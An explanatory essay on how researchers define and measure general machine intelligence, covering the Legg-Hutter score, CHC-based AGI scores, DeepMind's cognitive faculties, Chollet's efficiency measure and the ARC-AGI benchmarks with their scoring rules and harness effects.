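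Legg and Hutter reply that a definition need not be a practical test. They compare the score to randomness. A random sequence has no pattern, and nobody can check for every pattern, so statisticians check for many. If they defined randomness as passing a fixed list of checks, someone could build a patterned sequence that passed them all. The comparison is fair, but an approximation of the score must be quite accurate for the simplest environments, because overestimating an environment's complexity K by two bits cuts its weight to a quarter.

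The weights also fall steeply as environments get more complex. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe estimate that the 16 or so simplest environments would have about 95% of the weight. An agent that handled these perfectly and failed at everything else could outscore one that did reasonably well everywhere. An agent that solved very hard problems but was careless with simple ones would score badly.

In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, the economists Dominitz and Manski (2025) reject the reason for the weights. They say they know of no serious foundation for believing that simpler environments are more likely to be true. Simple and complex things, such as elementary particles and galaxies, exist side by side. Dominitz and Manski accept that simplicity matters when comparing how much computation algorithms need, but see no reason to extend the principle to the environments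 a decision maker is likely to face.

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe also complain that "simplicity" is vague. This objection is weaker, because K defines simplicity exactly after someone has chosen a reference machine. Their main objection is harder to answer. Weights over an infinite list must eventually become tiny to have a finite total, so most environments have to count for very little. But the weight doesn't have to halve with every bit, and Hernández-Orallo and Dowe mention alternatives that fall much more slowly. Legg and Hutter's weights are best understood as a choice about what to reward, and someone else could reasonably choose differently.

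Most computable tasks are unrelated to anything people want done. Legg and Veness looked through randomly generated environments and found that programs shorter than five symbols were not very interesting, while many of around 30 symbols seemed incomprehensible. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge the objection that an average over all computable worlds may be the wrong measure for systems meant to be useful in this one. Restricting the set of tasks would fix that but would require more assumptions about which tasks matter.

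### Two practical tests

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe designed the Anytime Universal Intelligence Test to measure any person, animal or machine, at any level of ability and any speed. The tester can stop it at any moment and still get a score, which becomes more accurate the longer the test runs. They made four main changes to the Legg-Hutter score:

- The agent must always be able to affect its future rewards. This excludes environments that pay the same whatever the agent does, including the permanent zero-reward traps in Leike and Hutter's proofs.
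- Rewards range from −1 to 1, and an agent that acts at random must average zero. A positive score therefore means that the agent did better than chance.
- A computable measure replaces K. It is a variant of Levin complexity, which adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length.
- The test adapts to the examinee's level, so that a capable agent does not spend most of its time on trivial environments.

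The first change excludes some ordinary games, such as draughts, where a player can reach a position in which every move loses. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe suggest changing the scoring so that losing later is better than losing sooner. Near-traps are still possible unless the tester also requires a minimum difference between rewards. For example, an environment could give only rewards between 0 and 0.01 after one bad move.

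*Comparing humans and AI agents* (Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues, 2011) reports a trial of a simplified version that did not adapt to the examinee or take speed into account. The trial compared 20 people from a university department with Q-learning, a basic algorithm that keeps a running estimate of how much reward each action leads to in each situation. The examinee moved among three to nine connected cells. Two other characters, Good and Evil, left positive and negative rewards, respectively, in the cells they visited. Both followed the same repeating pattern, and the examinee had to work out which was which and where they would go next. Each test had seven exercises totaling 350 steps.

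Q-learning averaged 0.259 and the people averaged 0.237, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both did worse when the movement pattern was more complex, so the test was measuring something. But Insa-Cabrera and colleagues did not consider Q-learning very intelligent, so they concluded that the test was not general enough.

One could instead conclude that people are not much better than Q-learning at this kind of task, as Legg and Hutter had thought possible. The test results would then be accurate, but they would not measure general intelligence, since the same people could also hold a conversation or plan a holiday, which Q-learning could not. However, the experiment is weak evidence against the Legg-Hutter score, because its environments came from a much narrower set than all computable ones and the experimenters had tuned Q-learning for this kind of task by trying 400 combinations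 of settings.

Legg and Veness's Algorithmic IQ test stayed closer to the original formula. They generated random programs in BF, a programming language with eight symbols, and used each program as an environment. Short programs come up more often by chance, so an unweighted average over the sample favours simple environments without the need to calculate K. This saves a lot of computation. The C-test, an earlier test based on letter sequences, needed more than two trillion program runs to find the complexity of one 15-symbol program.

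They discarded programs that ran for too long, and ran each remaining program twice, once with its rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random would average zero. Most agents faced 10,000 sampled programs per test. With 100,000 steps in each environment, the agents ranked as follows, from lowest to highest:

1. Random, which chooses actions at random
2. Freq, which tracks the average reward of each action and ignores observations
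3. Q(0), a simple form of Q-learning
4. Q(λ), a more general form of Q-learning
5. HLQ(λ), which also adjusts its own learning rate
6. MC-AIXI, a practical approximation of AIXI

Legg and Veness had expected this order. MC-AIXI did relatively worse in shorter runs because its complex model of the world took longer to learn, so even on a fixed machine the ranking depends on how much time the agents get. MC-AIXI consistently scored higher when it could search further during planning.

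Legg and Veness also varied the number of symbols on the reference machine's tape and the order in which it reported observations and rewards, and got qualitatively the same results. This is some evidence that the ranking doesn't depend on a lucky choice of machine, but every variant was still a version of BF. They describe their work as a single data point and call for tests on other machines. The agents also differed a lot in sophistication, so the experiment is little evidence of whether the test could rank two closely matched systems such as A and B.

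### Using the score as a scale

Legg and Hutter co-wrote *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein et al.), which uses their score to describe a continuum of intelligence, with human-level AGI as one region, ASI much further up, and AIXI at the end. The paper describes this use of the score as "not literal". It doesn't calculate the score for any system or give a number at which AGI or ASI begins. It uses the score to consider what happens as the range of tasks widens, and says that anyone who finds "all computable tasks" too broad could limit the range to tasks of current and future human interest. A strict limit would invalidate many of the proofs about AIXI.

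They also warn against comparing AIXI directly with a trained chatbot. AIXI is a method of learning, so it should be compared with a model's design and training procedure, scored over a whole lifetime of learning. Comparing it fairly with a trained model would require first giving AIXI the same training data. A specialised system might still do better on a particular set of benchmarks, but AIXI would eventually overtake it as the set broadened.

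Using the score as a scale avoids having to compute it, but the scale still depends on the choice of reference machine. If one system is much better than another at nearly everything, it will probably rank higher under most ordinary reference machines, which may be enough for a broad comparison between AGI and ASI. Two systems with different strengths are more like A and B, and either could rank higher depending on the reference machine. Genewein and colleagues expect real systems to have jagged profiles, with superhuman scores on some abilities and weak scores on others, even if the underlying scale is smooth.

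## Comparing a system with people, ability by ability

A single score doesn't show where a system is strong and where it is weak, so some researchers test the system separately on each of the mental abilities that psychologists have identified in people. They compare each score with a human baseline, and together these results form the system's cognitive profile.

### Turning a theory of human abilities into a score

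One detailed attempt uses Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory. The theory is based on factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. For example, people with large vocabularies also tend to know many facts but may be only average at rotating shapes in their heads, so vocabulary and facts belong to one group and shape rotation to another. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) summarises the theory as three layers, with over 80 narrow abilities at the bottom, 16 broad ones such as fluid reasoning in the middle, and one general factor at the top.

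In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as an AI with at least the "cognitive versatility and proficiency" of a well-educated adult. One of them, Kevin McGrew, had earlier combined Carroll's model with Cattell and Horn's. The team turned the combined model's broad abilities into ten domains, each worth 10% of an "AGI score", so 100% means AGI. They left out physical abilities such as touch and movement because they wanted to measure the mind rather than sensors and limbs.

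Every domain has several parts, each with its own points and pass mark. The table shows the parts of on-the-spot reasoning, which covers new problems that habit alone can't solve.

| Part | Points | Example | Main pass mark | GPT-5's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | 2 | Work out from a set of clues who is from Shanghai | 86% on a logic benchmark | 2 |
| Induction | 4 | Find the missing piece of a pattern (Raven's matrices), once in words and once in pictures | For each version, 1 point at the 50th percentile of people and 2 at the 90th | 2 |
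| Theory of mind | 2 | Say whether a shopper knows that the crisps in a can are mouldy | About 85% to 88% on two benchmarks | 2 |
| Planning | 1 | Fit three cities into a 14-day trip, using only the available flights | 90% on two benchmarks | 1 |
| Adaptation | 1 | Sort cards by an unstated rule that changes without warning | Fewer than 15 errors | 0 |

To test long-term memory storage, the tester shows the system something new, gives it about 48 hours' worth of other material, and then asks about the first item in a new session with external tools switched off. The system might have to name a face, retell the plot of a 3,000-word story or repeat a phone number. In another task, a user asks it to use the Oxford comma, and the tester checks a week later whether it still uses it without a reminder.

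Hendrycks and colleagues scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
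| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

Neither model could store anything long term, because neither kept learning after training. Users can work around this by putting a whole project into the model's input each time, but Hendrycks and colleagues expect that to fail for work that builds up over weeks. They warn that a system could score 90% overall and still have a form of amnesia, so they recommend reporting the score for each ability along with the total.

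A score of zero doesn't always mean that a model lacks the ability. To get the four points for not making things up, a model must give false answers to fewer than 5% of the questions on SimpleQA, a factual quiz. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) reports that GPT-5's rate was above 30%. A later model that cut this to 6% would be far more trustworthy but would still score zero.

The total is also a poor measure of how much work remains. Khoja, who co-wrote the definition, and Hiscott expect ordinary engineering to close most of the gaps but think memory storage needs a breakthrough. Gaining ten points in vision may therefore take a very different amount of time from gaining ten in memory.

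GPT-5's score of 57% is now well out of date. The model came out in August 2025, and a year later the Hendrycks and colleagues project page still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Nobody seems to have published a full score for a newer model. The Khoja and Hiscott essay gave even odds of a score of at least 95% by the end of 2028. When the magazine AI Frontiers cross-posted the essay, it quoted Khoja as more confident in this forecast because of the latest models.

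One advantage of this approach is that psychologists drew up the list of abilities long before the debate about chatbots. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that dropping a domain after a system fails it would require openly revising the definition. But Hendrycks and colleagues still had to choose the tasks, pass marks and weights. For example, they count long-term storage and retrieval as two domains, while the 16-ability list treats them as one ability. Merging the two and weighting the resulting nine domains equally would raise GPT-5's total to about 61%.

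Hendrycks and colleagues specified tasks instead of a fixed set of questions, so testers can switch to better benchmarks as old ones leak or become saturated. This makes scores less reliable, and the researchers accept that different graders may reach different totals for the same system.

### DeepMind's ten faculties

Burnell and colleagues drew up their list in March 2026 from a wider range of evidence, including laboratory experiments, brain imaging and studies of patients. They list eight basic faculties:

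- perception
- generation, which means producing text, speech or actions
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition
- executive functions, such as planning, resisting habits and switching between tasks

Two composite faculties, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of the basic ones at once.

The difference between the two lists matters for a system like GPT-5, which earned 29 of its 57 points from knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics. DeepMind's list has no separate faculties for these. It puts knowledge under memory and reading under perception, and splits mathematics between reasoning and problem solving. It also counts attention, metacognition and social cognition as faculties, which have no domains of their own in the CHC version. A system that is good mainly at school subjects would probably look weaker on DeepMind's profile.

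The protocol has three stages:

1. Give the system a broad set of tasks aimed at each faculty. The tasks should be private, to prevent contamination, and a third party should check both the tasks and the results. They should also vary in format and in how hard people find them.
2. Give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education, equivalent to finishing high school in the US.
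3. For each faculty, work out what percentage of those people the system outperforms.

Burnell and colleagues describe three possible results but don't name any as the point where AGI begins. A system that scores below the median on any faculty will probably struggle with some real work. A system above the median on all ten faculties will probably do well in many settings. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone in the sample. The researchers considered requiring a system to beat the best person in the sample, but the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to estimate.

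Few people would score above the median on every faculty. If the faculties were unrelated, about one person in a thousand would do so. If every pair had a correlation of 0.5 and scores followed a normal distribution, the figure would be one in eleven. A system that just passes this test therefore has a more even profile than most people.

### Testing the whole system

Burnell and colleagues prefer to test whole systems, including their built-in tools, partly because the parts may be hard to separate. They add that the brain also consists of connected modules, and that we test people with all of them in place.

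The choice of harness can have a large effect on a score. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive environments, with a standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between requests. Someone comparing models would want the standard-harness score, but someone deciding whether to use the system would want the score for the harness they plan to use.

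Tools can also change what a task measures. If a system can search the internet, a history quiz tests its ability to search instead of its memory. Burnell and colleagues say testers must decide which tools to allow for each task, and must at least give the human participants the same ones.

The two frameworks could therefore produce different ratings for a system that saves notes in a file and reads them two days later. Under DeepMind's approach, a built-in notebook counts towards memory because the framework measures what a system can do, not how it does it. Hendrycks and colleagues switch off external tools and regard search as a workaround that hides a weakness. Similarly, someone who writes everything in a diary may never miss an appointment, which is enough for an employer, but a neurologist would learn little from it about that person's memory.

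### What has come of the framework so far

DeepMind published its framework with profiles of three imaginary systems. It also launched a contest on Kaggle, a site for data science competitions, to collect tests of the five faculties where Burnell and colleagues saw the largest gaps, including executive functions. The contest offered $200,000 in prizes and took entries until 16 April 2026, with results due on 1 June. *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026) describes how one entrant built a benchmark for executive functions. No one appears to have published a full profile of a real system yet, so the protocol is still mostly a plan.

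In November 2026, DeepMind released a related benchmark, which *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, 2026) presents as a test of reliability. Kelly also co-authored the framework. The benchmark has 544 simple prompts, on tasks such as counting blocks or reading a sign. They come in groups of four, one question and three variations on it, to test whether a model gets the answer right every time. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%, according to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026). Mistakes on such easy prompts are useful evidence of jaggedness, since the same models can solve graduate-level mathematics, but the benchmark doesn't place the models on a scale of human performance for each faculty.

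### Levels of AGI

DeepMind had proposed a simpler scheme in 2023. *Levels of AGI*, by Morris and colleagues, classifies systems in a grid by performance and breadth. The grid has a level for software with no AI and five higher levels of performance, each of which can apply to a narrow or a general system.

| Level | Performance on most of the relevant tasks | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
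|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Early rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| Competent | At least the median skilled adult | Smart speakers | None |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammar checkers | None |
| Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue | None |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures | None |

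A general system at the top level would be ASI. One system can also have two ratings. Morris and colleagues put the leading chatbots at emerging AGI, and at the competent level only for some narrow tasks, such as short essays. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) incorrectly describes the scheme as putting current systems at competent narrow AI and not at any level of AGI.

Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel object that the scheme treats breadth as all or nothing. Performance has five levels, but a system is either narrow or general. If "general" means competent at most tasks, a system competent at 45% of them is narrow, while systems competent at 55% and 95% are both simply general. The objection is fair, and a profile largely answers it by showing whether a system falls short on one faculty or on six. The grid is still easier to use in a conversation or a law, where someone eventually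 has to set a threshold.

### Which people set the human level

The three schemes compare machines with different people. Morris and colleagues use adults who already have the skill in question, so they would compare a machine's English writing with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. Burnell and colleagues use a broad sample of adults who finished secondary school. Hendrycks and colleagues use a well-educated adult, whom they represent with a set of pass marks rather than a sample of people.

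The choice of comparison group matters little for abilities nearly everyone has, such as recognising a chair, but it matters a lot for calculus. Many adults have forgotten whatever calculus they learned, so a machine that solves one problem in ten might beat the median of a broad sample while doing far worse than the median person who still uses calculus. A broad sample is suitable for testing whether a machine matches people in general, but testing whether it can replace a specialist calls for a skilled sample.

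The "well-educated adult" in the CHC definition is also more capable than the phrase suggests. Full marks for induction require a score at the 90th percentile, so about nine people in ten would lose points on it. Many of the knowledge tests require the top grade in an Advanced Placement exam, which American students take after a college-level course in high school. That grade often puts a student at about the 80th percentile or higher among those who take the exam. Full marks in mathematics also require multivariable calculus.

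Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a score of 100% represents someone "highly proficient" in everything tested, not simply someone with a degree. But they give no total for any real person, so nobody can tell how far GPT-5's 57% was below a typical graduate's score. Burnell and colleagues criticise existing tests of this kind for lacking robust comparisons with people. Giving the whole set of tasks to a few hundred people would be cheap compared with training a model.

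### Whether a human test measures the same thing in a machine

Psychologists use Raven's matrices to measure reasoning because most people can see the shapes easily, so poor eyesight rarely causes errors. Khoja and Hiscott report that leading models did worse than most people when given the puzzles as pictures. When given descriptions in words instead, the same models scored 15 to 40 points higher and beat most people. In another test, an engineer enlarged some grid puzzles without changing their logic, and the models did much worse. The pictures were apparently testing perception as well as reasoning. Half the induction points in the CHC score depend on pictures, so a model with poor visual perception loses reasoning points.

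In the Stroop task, people name the ink colour of a printed word. They take longer when the word names a different colour, such as "red" printed in blue ink, and this extra time is called the Stroop effect. Hendrycks and colleagues test how quickly a system can name things by requiring an effect of less than 90 milliseconds. But a machine that took ten seconds over every word, matching or not, would have an effect of zero and would pass.

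Even a simple memory task can test different abilities in people and language models. A person who hears "Fleep, Zorp, Glim, Chair" and must put the words in alphabetical order has to keep them in mind. A language model can look back at the words in its input, so a correct answer shows that it can use its input but gives little evidence of how much it can remember without looking back.

Hendrycks and colleagues recognise part of this difficulty. Reasoning tests predict people's scores on many other tests, but this may not be true of AI systems, so they give reasoning no extra weight. The same doubt applies to the ten domains. Psychologists grouped the abilities by how people's scores vary together, and models' scores might produce quite different groups. Desai and colleagues found that answer format predicted similar rankings better than subject did, which suggests that this is a real possibility.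 Researchers could check by running the same analysis on many models, provided the tests covered all ten domains.

For now, these lists are safer to use as checklists of what people can do than as maps of how a machine's abilities are organised. If a system fails an item that nearly everyone passes, it lacks something people have, whatever the cause. Concluding that its *reasoning* is weak requires more evidence, such as the same failure in words, pictures and sound. Burnell and colleagues ask for each faculty to be tested in several formats, which would provide some of that evidence.

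Covering ten domains also doesn't guarantee that a system can cope with new conditions. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out that the CHC definition doesn't require skills to transfer to conditions unlike those in the test.

### Abilities to drop and abilities to add

Some human abilities may not be necessary for general intelligence. A person blind from birth can be generally intelligent, but would lose the ten points for visual processing and most of the four for visual working memory. Vision would be hard to justify under Bakshi's rule of keeping only the abilities a general intelligence needs. Long-term memory is easier to justify, because a system that forgets every session can't build on earlier work unless something outside it keeps a record.

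Speed is also doubtful as an ability. It is one of Hendrycks and colleagues' ten domains, so moving an unchanged model to faster chips could raise its AGI score. Burnell and colleagues left speed out of their faculties because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. They still recommend measuring it on every task, since a self-driving car, for example, has to notice a hazard in time to react.

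People perceive text by sight, hearing or touch, whereas a language model receives it directly. Burnell and colleagues ask only that an AGI understand a text at least as well as a person who reads it on a page. They also think some systems could behave intelligently without every sense, although each additional sense would probably help.

The lists omit some things that machines can do and people can't. Burnell and colleagues give the examples of lidar, which measures distances with laser light, and the direct generation of images. Hendrycks and colleagues, however, give three points for generating images and short videos, though they acknowledge that people often need tools to do this.

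A larger omission is that the scores don't measure how far a system exceeds human level. GPT-5 reads much faster than people do, but it gets one point for reading speed, the same as if it only matched them. Percentiles have the same limit, because a system that slightly outperforms everyone and one that outperforms everyone a thousandfold both rank at the top. This hardly matters for a claim about AGI, but it leaves out most of what a tester would want to know about a claim of ASI.

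### Where belief revision falls

Belief revision is a change in what a system holds true, or how firmly, in response to evidence. It is not a separate domain or faculty in either list.

In the CHC version, the closest test of whether a system can change its mind is the card-sorting task, worth one point out of a hundred. The system learns only whether each choice was right or wrong, and must give up its rule when the feedback changes. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero. However, the rule is arbitrary and the feedback is always correct, whereas outside a test, evidence is often unreliable and the system may have good reasons for its belief. One other task checks whether a system remembers a week later that a user has changed jobs or weight, but it shares a single point with matters such as comma preferences.

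DeepMind's list divides the components of belief revision among several faculties. It puts updating stored knowledge under learning, removing outdated or wrong information under memory, and finding the best explanation for a set of observations under reasoning. Noticing and correcting errors are part of metacognition, and handling contradictory information is an executive function.

A system could do well on separate tests of all these abilities and still fail to combine them. It might notice that a report contradicts its earlier answer, explain the contradiction correctly when asked, and then repeat the earlier answer. This failure might not show up in the separate scores, so testing belief revision requires a task that follows one belief from the first answer, through the new evidence, to the next decision that depends on it.

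## Testing how efficiently a system learns something new

A cognitive profile shows what a system can do when tested, but not how much practice it needed to get there. Two people may play the piano equally well, one after a year of lessons and the other after ten. Hearing them play wouldn't reveal who learns faster, but having them both learn an unfamiliar instrument might.

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns its starting knowledge and its experience into skill at unfamiliar tasks. He argues that developers can produce skill at any task they know about in advance, either by writing the solution into the program or by training it on so many examples that the test contains nothing new. A school could similarly raise its exam results by giving pupils the answers or drilling them on thousands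 of past papers, but the marks would then be a poor measure of how well the pupils learn.

### Chollet's measure

The measure uses four quantities:

- Scope is the set of tasks on which someone compares the systems.
- Priors (P) are what a system already knows about a task before it starts, as a share of the full solution.
- Experience (E) is the relevant new information the system receives while practising, also as a share of the solution. Noise doesn't count, and neither does repetition of something the system has already learned.
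- Generalisation difficulty (GD) is how far the practice falls short of preparing the system for the test.

Chollet illustrates generalisation difficulty with a program that learns to label numbers. During practice, −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true", so the simplest rule that fits both is to label positive numbers "true". The test includes −0.1, which is also "true", so the rule fails. A longer program that stored both examples and copied the label of the nearer one would label −0.1 correctly.

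Chollet measures these shares with Kolmogorov complexity, written H. Let S be the shortest program that does well enough on the test, R the shortest program that handles the practice perfectly, and M the system before practice. H(S | M) is the length of the shortest program that produces S when given M as input.

P = [H(S) − H(S | M)] / H(S)

GD = H(S | R, M) / H(S)

E adds up how many bits closer to S the new data could bring the system at each step of practice, and divides the total by H(S). The system's intelligence is the average, over all tasks in the scope, of

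ω × θ × Σ p(C) × GD / (P + E)

θ is the skill level the tester requires, and ω is the value the tester places on reaching it. C is one possible course of practice, and p(C) is its probability. The sum covers only the courses that bring the system to θ, so a system that learns a task half the time gets less credit than one that always learns it.

Suppose two systems start with a tenth of the solution (P = 0.1) and reach the required skill on a task with a GD of 0.6. The faster learner needs an E of 0.3, so its ratio is 0.6/(0.1 + 0.3), or 1.5. The slower one needs an E of 0.7, so its ratio is 0.6/(0.1 + 0.7), or 0.75. A third system that starts with the whole solution has nothing left to generalise, so its GD and its ratio are both 0, even if it performs perfectly.

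As with the Legg-Hutter score, nobody can calculate these values exactly. The formula also leaves out computation, so a system that tries a billion programs after each example can score as well as one that finds the answer immediately. Chollet mentions efficiency in computation, time, energy and risk as possible additions.

Chollet argues that the scope has to come from people, because no learner is good at everything. People are good at finding the shortest route through a few cities on a map, but they do worse than a very simple rule of thumb at finding the longest one. Chollet therefore rejects Legg and Hutter's single scale for all agents.

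*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) questions whether efficient learning covers everything people mean by intelligence, but accepts it as a sign of intelligence. That seems right, since an old judge may learn new software more slowly than a trainee and still give better verdicts. Chollet claims only that his definition is useful for building tests, not that it is the one true definition.

### The puzzles

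Chollet published the first test, now called ARC-AGI-1, alongside the definition. No test can remove the need for prior knowledge altogether, so Chollet tried to restrict this one to knowledge that people are born with. He relied on a theory in developmental psychology called Core Knowledge, which covers objects, agents with goals, small numbers, and basic geometry such as inside and outside. The puzzles use no words or arrows, and solving them doesn't require knowledge of everyday things such as cats.

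Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, up to 30 by 30 cells. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In a simple puzzle of this kind, the first pair shows a green ring around one black cell, which turns yellow. The rule could be that black cells between two green ones turn yellow, or that completely enclosed cells do. In the second pair, the green shape has a gap at the bottom and the black cell between its sides stays black, so the rule must be to fill whatever is completely enclosed. The new grid has a large, crooked loop and another with a gap, and the solver should fill only the closed one.

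People spend about 30 seconds on an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, according to the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded to run the tests. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that people spend about 300 seconds on a puzzle from ARC-AGI-2, a 2025 version in the same format whose puzzles each combine several rules. The program that won the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles by brute force, trying combinations of operations that its designers had written by hand.

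Developers can also improve a model's skill at these puzzles by having it invent millions of similar ones, solve them and check the answers, then training it on the reasoning that succeeded. The foundation believes that something like this has happened with both tests, by accident or design. As evidence, it cites a puzzle given to Google's Gemini 3 as bare digits. The model correctly wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" in its reasoning, although nothing in the instructions linked digits to colours. This shows that the model's training data included ARC material, which is easy to find online, but it is much weaker evidence that anyone trained the model on millions of imitations.

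### An interactive game

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 small games. In one of the public games, tu93, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a few available actions, with no instructions or stated goal. The player can learn what an action does only by trying it. AutumnBench, a test of belief revision, also uses interactive worlds.

The ARC-AGI-3 game tu93 is a kind of maze. The player has to work out which cells they control, what blocks the way and what ends the level. There are also guards and moving patrols, so a clear route may not stay clear. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the model handled the game when it could write its own code. The model started with a program for finding routes, added one for combat and one for patrols, and used a fourth to check its predictions against what happened. ARC Prize's *Measuring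 Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that nine of the 13 people who tried tu93 finished all nine levels.

The designers tried to prevent luck and prior knowledge from helping. They rejected levels that random play solved more than once in 10,000 attempts, except the easy first level, which serves as a tutorial. They avoided letters, real-world pictures and conventions such as green for "go". Ten people tried each game, and at least two had to finish it.

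### Scoring a level

The score compares the system's actions with those of people playing for the first time. Only actions that affect the game count, so a system can think for as long as it likes between moves. Suppose five people finish a level in 14, 17, 20, 28 and 45 actions. The human baseline, h, is the middle result, 20. (With an even number of finishers, it is the slower of the middle two.) If the system takes a actions, its score for the level is

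(h / a)²

If a person takes 20 actions, a system that takes 25 scores (20/25)², or 64%. A system that takes 40 scores 25%, rather than the 50% it would score without squaring, and one that takes 100 scores 4%.

A system that beats the baseline can score up to 115% on a level, which partly makes up for slower levels. (The published equation applies this cap before squaring, which would allow 132%, but the accompanying text gives 115%.) Later levels count for more, so the weights in a five-level game are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. A system that matches the baseline on the first three levels, scores 64% on the fourth and never finishes the fifth gets (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.64)/15, or 57%. Its game score also can't exceed the weighted share of levels it finished, here 67%. The final result is the average over all games.

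To save money, testers stop a system when it reaches five times the baseline on a level. *ARC-AGI-3* calls the effect on scores negligible because a level completed that slowly would earn almost nothing. That is true of the level itself, but the levels come in order, so a system stopped on level 2 also loses the chance to apply what it learned there to levels 3 to 5.

The baseline is also more demanding than "human level" suggests. ARC Prize's claim that people can solve 100% of the games means that at least two people finished each one. On the public games, people finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would have scored 48%. Scoring 100% requires matching the typical successful player on every kind of game, which few people could do.

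In April 2026, ARC Prize made the baseline easier by changing it from the second-best player on each level to the median player. It said that one person's lucky choice could otherwise set the standard for a whole level. The best models still scored below 1%, so the change was not made to help a system that had just missed the baseline.

### From 3% to 100%

*ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet and colleagues, 2025) reported that OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on the benchmark in May 2025. By December, ARC Prize had verified a score of 37.6% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The later ARC-AGI-2 scores in the table come from ARC Prize's *Results*. It gives one score for each GPT family, so the model named may not be the one that earned the score. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes ARC Prize's two ARC-AGI-3 scores for GPT-6.2 Astra.

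| Date | System | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | ARC-AGI-3, provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | o3 | 3% | — | — |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | — | — |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | — | 0.5% | — |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% | 7.8% | — |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 95.0% | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |

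Opus 4.6 had the highest score of the four models that ARC Prize tested at the launch of ARC-AGI-3. Six months later, GPT-6 Astra with the provider adapter used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model has learned how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines could finish the games.

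Machines still cost far more than human testers. The 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its testers about $13 per game attempted.

### What the harness changes

OpenAI found two causes of GPT-5.6 Sol's low score in the standard harness. After every action, the harness deleted the model's private reasoning and kept only the moves and some brief notes. When the record grew past 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much.

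The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports ARC Prize's defense that using one standard setup, with no settings from any provider, keeps the comparison fair. Starting with GPT-6, ARC Prize has also reported a second score, using an adapter with the provider's own memory management features. It says the two setups measure different things.

The standard harness tests whether a model can solve a game while deciding for itself what to write down, whereas the adapter tests the system much as customers use it. The adapter seems better suited to Chollet's question of how efficiently a system learns, because the human testers also remembered their reasoning from one move to the next. ARC Prize originally objected to harnesses on the grounds that a future AGI shouldn't need task-specific help, but the adapter isn't designed for these games.

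Lost reasoning may not explain the whole gap. With the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, depending on how much reasoning effort the testers requested. With the adapter, it always scored at least 96.7%, even with reasoning effort set to "none", where it scored 35.2% with the standard harness. At that setting, the model should have had little private reasoning to preserve, so the handling of long records probably matters a lot too.

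The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objects to the widely quoted jump from 7.8% to 99.9% because it compares a score from one harness with a score from the other. On the standard harness alone, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large increase. The choice of harness can also change which model ranks higher. Mowshowitz gives Claude Fable 5.2 79% and GPT-6.2 Astra 70.3% on the standard harness, while ARC Prize's results page, which doesn't label the harness, lists Fable 5.2 at 97.7% and GPT-6.2 at 100%.

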